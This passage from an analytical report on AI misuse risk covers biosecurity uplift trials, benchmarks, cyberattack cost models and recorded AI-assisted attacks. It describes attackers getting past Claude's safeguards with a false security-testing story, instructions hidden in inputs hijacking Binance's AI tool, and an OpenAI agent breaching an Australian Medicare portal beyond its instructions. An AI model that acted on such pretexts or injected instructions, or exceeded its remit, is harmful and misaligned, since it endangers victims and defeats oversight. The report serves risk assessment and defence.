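| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

In the last row, the researchers gave all participants the scientific paper that the problem was based on. The web-only group didn't have to find it, which probably removed much of the advantage a model would have provided. This baseline suits an attacker who already has the key document, but not one starting from nothing, so the same model could show a large uplift or none depending on what the researchers hand out. The result is also less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

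Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 22.2%, but they worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they were easier to beat than experts with more time. The small number of participants is another weakness. Ten people can answer hundreds of questions, but the results still represent only ten novices, some of whom had experience writing prompts or testing models.

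### Why knowledge and laboratory work gave different answers

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of it. A test question is already written out, usually in an expert's vocabulary, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model and recognize whether the reply makes sense.

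Novices are bad at telling when an answer is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who used models were right only about 45% of the time when they were 100% sure of an answer. A wrong answer loses a few points on a test, but in a laboratory it can ruin every later step. If a job has ten steps and the model has a 90% chance of giving correct advice on each, someone who can't spot the mistakes has only about a 35% chance of getting through all ten.

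The models in the laboratory trial gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often made mistakes in molecular cloning, which required them to analyze DNA sequences and choose materials. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, which suggests that more access alone wouldn't have improved their results.

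The relative importance of the two results depends on the attacker. For a lone novice, the laboratory trial matters more, because that person has to do the physical work. The written tests more closely resemble the situation of a group that employs trained technicians but lacks a specialist's knowledge. Neither trial studied such a group, so a developer concerned about one would need a different trial, with experienced laboratory workers in both arms.

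### Ten problems and the proposed remedies

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. The trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Two of the paper's ten authors also worked on the laboratory trial, and only one of the interviewees worked at an AI company.

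The paper identifies ten problems and nine kinds of remedy. The table covers the problems that matter most for trials about attackers.

| Problem | How it distorts the result | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | The average may not apply to the attacker | Measure skill, provide training, and balance the groups |
| Researchers choose different control groups | Two trials of the same model aren't comparable | Agree on standard control groups and state which tools the model replaces |
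| The control group secretly uses AI | Uplift looks smaller than it is | Block AI tools, monitor use, and let people confess afterward without a penalty |
| The model changes during the trial | The result doesn't describe any one model | Get developers to keep a fixed version available |
| The tasks cover only one route to harm | Finding no uplift says little about other routes | Build shared libraries of tasks |
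| Participants know whether they have AI | Expectations may change how hard they try | Keep the people who assess the results from knowing |

Secret use of AI by the control group makes a trial understate the uplift. If a fifth of the group had full use of the model, a true uplift of 10 points would be measured as 8. The laboratory trial blocked AI on the participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. Blocking will get harder as companies build AI into more ordinary software, and people who have never relied on AI will become harder to recruit for a control group.

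New models were also released during both biosecurity trials. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, and the participants with models could use it immediately. The comparison remained fair because everyone in the model group gained access at the same time, but it measured the effect of whatever models were available that summer. That may be the more realistic measurement for an attacker who will switch to the newest model, but it is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release one specific model.

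### Volunteers in place of attackers

Researchers can't recruit a random sample of terrorists, so they use volunteers, who have different motives, face no risk of arrest and can quit whenever they like. Paskov and colleagues accept that results from these volunteers depend on how well the tasks and incentives reproduce an attacker's behavior.

If attackers are more determined than volunteers, they will do better with or without a model. A trial can still be useful if it correctly measures the difference between the groups, but applying that difference to attackers requires an assumption about how it carries over. Suppose volunteers succeed 6% of the time without a model and 9% with one, and real attackers succeed 20% of the time without one. If the model adds the same number of percentage points for everyone, attackers reach 23%. If it multiplies everyone's chances by 1.5, they reach 30%.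 The trial can't show which is right, so researchers should report both estimates and explain which they consider more plausible.

Determination could also change how people use the model. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought such a user might succeed after six months of learning. Participants in the laboratory trial got four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them. An attacker with months to prepare would probably get more out of the model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

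A trial could address this by adding a third group, made up of expert AI users with no background in biology. If they did no better than ordinary novices, the worry about untrained users would be much weaker.

### Trials that finish after the next release

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models, and today's are far more capable still. Repeating a trial takes much longer than rerunning a set of test questions, because researchers have to recruit new people.

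Small trials are faster to run. Anthropic ran trials with novices before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the notable uplift in those trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But earlier trials sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, which makes their results hard to interpret. If four of five people succeed with a model and one of five without it, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

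A developer may reasonably add safeguards when such weak evidence suggests danger, because adding them by mistake does less harm than missing a serious risk. Evidence this weak would be a poor reason to remove safeguards.

A finding of little or no uplift also becomes outdated much sooner than a finding of clear uplift, because the next model may do what the last one couldn't. If a 2025 model clearly helped novices, a stronger successor probably does too, and the developer can act without waiting for another trial. The laboratory trial mostly found little or no uplift, so it is now better evidence about what held novices back than about what current models would add.

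Paskov and colleagues also report some ways to save time. Researchers could first run the tasks with AI agents in place of people to find badly designed tasks. Companies that release a product in stages could compare the people who already have it with those still waiting. This comparison works for studying office workers but not bioweapons development, because a company can hardly expect customers to report their progress on a weapon.

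### Details that outsiders can't check

Publishing the full instructions for a dangerous task could help an attacker, so developers often release only a summary. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that it is often impossible to tell from a model's documentation whether participants had a day or a week. The researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews.

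However, most of what readers need to judge a trial can be published without giving anyone instructions for an attack. This includes the number of participants, their experience, the time they had, the control group's tools and the definition of success. Hong and colleagues published these details after consulting an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. Two of the trial's funders had a representative on that board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the models in question, but the funders had no authority over the design.

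Paskov and colleagues suggest protecting the details that should stay secret by giving readers different levels of access. A government agency could check the complete tasks while the public sees the design and the results. Most people would then be trusting the agency instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the agency is independent and has staff who understand trials.

### Writing down the attacker first

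Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants started work. They lowered the standard for success in one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. Readers can see the change and can be fairly confident that the researchers didn't make it to favor one result. Zhang's proposal to fix the attacker profile in advance would give readers the same confidence. Without a fixed profile, a developer that dislikes its results can decide that the participants were more skilled than the attacker it had in mind.

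The US standards agency, NIST, is now writing guidance on such trials. On November 24, 2026, it published a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), and asked for comments by February 22. "SI" here means AI. Researchers could use the comment period to argue for a standard form that records the attacker's skill, equipment, money and time, along with the control group's tools. Such a form would take little effort to complete, and it would let readers quickly see that the two biosecurity trials above studied different attackers.

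### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is much simpler than a trial. It gives a model a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers. NIST covers this kind of test in a separate draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026.

A benchmark score measures a property of the model, roughly its reliability in one subject. The score is the same whether the user is a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and it doesn't depend on what they could have found in a library without the model. It may also exceed what users achieve with the model's help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices who used models scored 25.3%.

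A developer that looks only at a model's benchmark score can also underestimate what a person and a model could do together. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

Benchmarks are still useful because a developer can run them on every new model. The developer could then run a trial only when scores rise well above those of the last model it tested with people, to measure how much of the improvement a novice can use. This approach would fail if the benchmark didn't cover the skill that holds attackers back, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so the developer should choose the benchmark questions based on the attacker profile.

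The two methods can also produce conflicting results for the same safeguard. Zhang and colleagues observed that refusing a dangerous question is often less effective than giving a plausible but wrong answer. A refusal prompts a determined person to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer can waste weeks of work. Such deception would count as a success in an uplift trial but as a failure of reliability and transparency in a property-based assessment. The failure matters because filters sometimes mistake honest scientists for attackers, and a scientist who gets a refusal at least knows to consult another source.

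## Cyberattack risk models checked against recorded attacks

An uplift trial measures how often people succeed at a task. The damage from attacks also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much each success costs the victim. Researchers have tried to estimate all of these quantities for cyberattacks, which are common enough that anyone can check the estimates against later attacks.

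The estimates use a longer version of the earlier formula for expected harm, with the number of attempts split in two:

**expected harm = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × harm per success**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI draws more criminals into extorting companies and makes each of them busier and more successful.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
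| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Attempts each per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 |

A developer that tested only success rates would see the rise from 1% to 1.5% and predict $30 million of harm, missing $24 million of the $34 million increase.

Even with all four numbers, how much of the increase is due to the better success rate depends on the order in which the factors change. The better success rate adds $10 million if it comes first, but $18 million if it comes last, when there are already 3,600 attempts a year. Ranking the factors therefore requires a rule for dividing the increase among them.

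### The costly steps of an attack

An attack chain is the series of stages that an attacker has to get through. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use a standard version with seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, or studying the target
2. weaponization, or preparing the tools
3. delivery of the tools to the target
4. exploitation of a weakness to get in
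5. installation of something that keeps the access open
6. command and control of the compromised machines
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing or locking data

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a sharp drop in their cost. Complex attacks have mostly been limited to well-resourced attackers because some stages, which the researchers call bottlenecks, are expensive. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take experts months.

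Suppose an attack takes 100 hours: 60 to find a way in, 25 to move through the network and 15 for everything else. A model that did the other work instantly would save 15 hours, while one that found the way in ten times faster would save 54. The attack would then take 46 hours, more than half of them spent moving through the network. Testers would have to design new tests because the bottleneck would have moved.

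The framework has four steps. First, the researchers choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of groceries to measure inflation. Second, they look for bottlenecks in those attacks, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of what each stage cost. Third, they test models on tasks that resemble the bottlenecks. Fourth, they score how much cheaper a model makes the attacks.

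The basket contains seven kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. The researchers chose them by analyzing more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, which is a much firmer basis than imagining what attackers might do. But one of the main sources was how known hacking groups had used Google's own model, Gemini, so the basket may underrepresent beginners whose activity nobody tracks.

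Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11 of them, including 1 of the 12 hard ones.

| Skill | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% |

The model often failed because it mistyped commands or kept trying generic strategies. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also thought evaluators had focused on AI's ability to exploit flaws and neglected concealment, where the model did best.

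The framework concerns attackers' costs, but the tests recorded whether the model found a hidden piece of text within 30 commands. Estimating an attacker's savings in hours or dollars from those results takes judgment. The shares of challenges solved are also rough because there were so few challenges.

Two AI models have solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on December 1, 2026 with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

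### Nine attacks in numbers

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored developers' safety frameworks, has quantified all four factors of the formula. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine scenarios, each with its own attacker, target and method. The attackers cover all five of RAND's tiers, from amateurs sending phishing emails to states conducting their top-priority espionage. Each scenario's model produces an expected economic loss per year.

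Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. They count a tactic as a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before, and multiplying these chances gives the overall chance of success.

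Attackers can complete some steps in more than one way. If an attacker can try two ways in, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 44%. An attacker with time for only one would pick the better and have a 30% chance. The 44% figure is correct only if the two are independent. A company that defends poorly against one probably defends poorly against the other, in which case the true figure is lower.

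The baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. The researchers estimated it from case studies and published figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. An expert reviewed each model. The data are limited because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

**Adding AI.** Two benchmarks represent what a model can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts consider the hardest task that a model can solve and estimate how each factor would change if attackers had that model. For ransomware against a small company, this took 50 estimates per expert, because there were ten factors and five difficulty levels. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

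The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts made estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This process was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the full set by simulating five different experts. A human expert checked these estimates for implausible values. The researchers then drew many random values from the estimated ranges to get a range for the total loss.

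### What the nine models suggested

With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing and fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. No factor dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest driver in any of them.

Murray and colleagues divide the credit between factors by taking the logarithm of each multiplier, so the order of the factors doesn't affect the result. In the extortion example, the logarithms of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.5 are about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41. The extra attackers therefore get 18% of the credit, and the attempts and the success rate get 41% each.

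Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, which is hard when one expert rates a risk "moderate" and another rates it "high". This seems a good reason, and the details reveal several weak points.

In the one scenario with both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These errors multiply, so if two factors are each 70% too low, the total is only 9% of what it should be. In places, the human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

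The benchmarks also fit some scenarios badly. The largest increase was for phishing, which consists mainly of deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests that ability. The simulated experts reasoned sensibly that models could already write personalized emails, but they were asked to infer this from scores on hacking puzzles, which have little to do with writing emails.

The fall in espionage is the strangest result. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them, so they lowered several factors slightly. Because the factors are multiplied together, a 10% drop in all four lowers the total by 34%.

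Part of the fall may also come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline estimate is that an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. If a simulated expert then estimates that an attack with AI costs about $1.2 million, with little uncertainty, the typical cost rises but the average falls by more than half, because the estimate no longer includes the rare $20 million attack. Murray and colleagues noticed this pattern in their results.

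### A forecast from 2025

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler assessment that is easier to check. It adopts the idea of marginal risk and rates AI's effect on each step of the attack chain on four levels: no demonstrated effect, research papers only, some real attacks, and large-scale use.

| Step | Highest level of AI use they found |
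|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Some real attacks |
| Weaponization | Some real attacks |
| Delivery, exploitation and installation | Some real attacks, but only research on keeping access |
| Command and control | Some real attacks, but mostly research |
| Actions on objectives | Large-scale use |
| Attacks on people, such as phishing | Large-scale use |

The high rating for actions on objectives partly reflects how companies report attacks. Most reports describe the final damage but not the steps that led to it, so AI's contribution to those steps is hard to see. Overall, Guo and colleagues found that most AI-driven attacks on computer systems were still research demonstrations, while criminals were already using AI against people on a large scale.

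They predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term and could make attacks easier to carry out, particularly in the first two steps.

Guo and colleagues' scale measures how widely attackers use AI, which is different from marginal risk. If every phishing group used a model to correct its spelling, phishing would get the top rating even if no more victims fell for the emails. They also cite large increases in social engineering and voice phishing since ChatGPT appeared, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate AI's effect from other changes over the same period.

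### The attacks on record

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing defenses, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

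A year later, attackers other than states could also carry out attacks like this. ARTEX is a free program that takes a goal in ordinary language and directs AI agents to pursue it on a computer network. It has no model of its own, so users connect one. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorized security testing, and attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). One campaign against South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states were using the program.

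The NCSC published its own findings on November 24 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) broadened the earlier warning about ARTEX to cover automated attacks in general. The FBI identified no groups and announced no arrests, but the federal agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

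Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

| Attacks | Attackers | Models | What AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude, through the coding tool Claude Code | AI did 80–90% of the work |
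| ARTEX, since August 2026 | Criminals and states, some with little expertise | Mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models | Some intrusions took less than three hours |
| NCSC findings, since September 2026 | Not named | Cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers | Attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent |
| Japan, October 2026 | Not named | Not named | Breach reports rose sharply, and many are thought to involve AI |
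| FBI warning, since October 2026 | Not named | Not named, though ARTEX was one of the tools | Attackers automated most stages and moved much faster than people |

People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks in cases described as "automated", according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), so attacker profiles remain useful. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to change how quickly and efficiently they pursue it.

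### More attacks with familiar methods

In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI adds speed and scale, which describes the attacks of late 2026 well. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. Martin reports that the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. They could find within minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

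An uplift trial could easily miss this change. If researchers gave skilled hackers a month to break into one network, those with an agent might do no better than those without one. The difference would appear only if the researchers gave the hackers less time or counted how many networks they could attack in that month.

Guo and colleagues' predictions also held up well. Attacks have moved from research demonstrations to widespread use against computer systems, and the FBI describes automation from reconnaissance to data theft. Guo and colleagues predicted that attackers would gain more than defenders in the short term. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, recently gave a matching warning, reasoning that automated defenses weren't yet mature enough to rely on.

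SaferAI's models appear to have done worse on attempts per attacker. The simulated experts expected attackers to limit their attempts because more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. But in a November alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that small groups could run several campaigns at once, on a scale previously out of their reach. Nobody has counted attempts per attacker, so the alert doesn't prove the estimate wrong. However, the estimate is of a quantity, and the simulated experts tended to underestimate quantities.

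The espionage result also looks doubtful. Murray and colleagues published it a month after Anthropic described a state-sponsored group that had handed most of its work to Claude, presumably because it thought Claude was worth using. The group could have been mistaken, and it may not belong to the top tier of attackers in SaferAI's scenario. But a model in which AI makes every part of state espionage slightly worse needs better support than simulated opinions.

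The Japanese figures fit the formula but can't show which factor changed. At the October rate, the regulator would receive about 1,600 reports in a month, at least eight times as many as in the spring. An eightfold rise could come from twice as many attackers each making twice as many attempts with twice the chance of success, or from eight times as many attackers with no better tools. A breach at one supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of successful attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

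Reports of the same attack can differ even on whether the attempts succeeded. The FBI's November alert stated that a breach affecting customers of a backup service "enabled access to" more than 2,250 other organizations' accounts. The version JC Post published six days later said the breach resulted in attempted sign-ins to those accounts. Both versions give the same number, but it belongs to a different factor in the formula depending on which version is used.

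Counts of newly discovered software flaws, which seemed to favor defenders, are also inconclusive. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that on November 3 the NCSC was warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase along with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks. These observations are compatible if attackers mostly used forgotten keys and badly configured systems, which those counts don't include.

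### Cheap models and the wrong baseline

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had the best available AI with no working safeguards. The assumption about safeguards held up. In the espionage campaign, a false story was enough to get past Claude's safeguards. According to the FBI, ARTEX users preferred DeepSeek's models partly because they had no apparent guardrails when users presented their requests as security testing.

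The first half fits less well, because many attackers chose cheap models over the best ones, so their attacks understate what a stronger model could do. The models that solved the British hacking exercise may give attackers the breakthrough abilities that Rodriguez and colleagues didn't find. Murray and colleagues' method can account for this without new interviews, because they also estimated the harm for a future AI that solves every task in the benchmarks, and found considerably higher risks.

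The attackers' preferences also make it harder to judge any single model. A company's new model may add little to what ARTEX users can already do with a cheap open model, so the company can accurately report a small uplift while the number of attacks rises.

ARTEX's developer took it down on October 8, but copies and a commercial version remained, and the program kept spreading. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and companies testing their own defenses, so the count is a poor estimate of the number of attackers.

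### How defenders can use the attack chain

The attack chain helps organizations decide what to fix. Automated attackers quickly combine several minor faults into full control of a system, so the FBI advises organizations to start with weaknesses on a path to something valuable instead of working down a general severity ranking. A team that assesses each fault separately might leave three "low" ones in place without noticing that together they give an attacker access to the payroll.

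Speed also matters. The agents are noisy and so easy to detect for now, but detection doesn't help much if the attack ends before anyone responds. A security team that takes four hours to investigate an alarm could respond in time to an intruder who needs a week, but not to one who needs three hours. The FBI therefore recommends that organizations cut off compromised accounts automatically and have staff review the decision afterward. This will sometimes lock out an honest employee, which none of the four factors takes into account.

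According to the NCSC, standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw, which also limits how much of the harm can be attributed to AI. In the formula, a company that removes forgotten keys lowers every attacker's chance of success, whichever AI model they use.

### An AI tool that belonged to the victim

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, 2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

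In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the use of Binance's own AI tool was the only new element of the hack and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, a model of their own would have given the thieves almost no marginal uplift, and denying them access to any model would not have stopped them. An assessor would have had a better chance of finding the problem by treating Binance's tool as an asset and examining who could influence it and what it could do on the company's systems. The FBI's December advice for this general kind of weakness is that an AI tool that reads emails or invoices from outside, where attackers can hide instructions, shouldn't be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

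An attacker profile would still have helped Binance decide how much to spend on security. A group willing to prepare for months and hold fake interviews will get past defenses that would discourage a beginner.

The theft also shows how much the last factor in the formula, the loss per attack, can vary. It cost more than 100 years of the extortion in the opening example, which would cost $54 million a year. A risk model that uses an average loss per attack is accurate only if it estimates such rare disasters well, and the simulated experts tended to leave them out.

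### A breach with no apparent attacker

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

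The intruder was the company's own agent, and the reports don't describe a criminal directing it, so there seems to have been no attacker. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

The formula gives an expected harm of zero when there are no attackers, however capable the agent is. SaferAI's scenarios have the same gap. If nobody ordered the breach, it belongs with the incidents that NIST and its partner agencies define as having no adversary, and the relevant test is whether the agent stays within its instructions.

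From the portal's side, though, the breach could have looked like any other automated intrusion. To tell whether someone had ordered it, investigators would need the agent's instructions, which the company that ran the agent would normally hold. For about three months, the Australian government didn't know it had any reason to ask for them.
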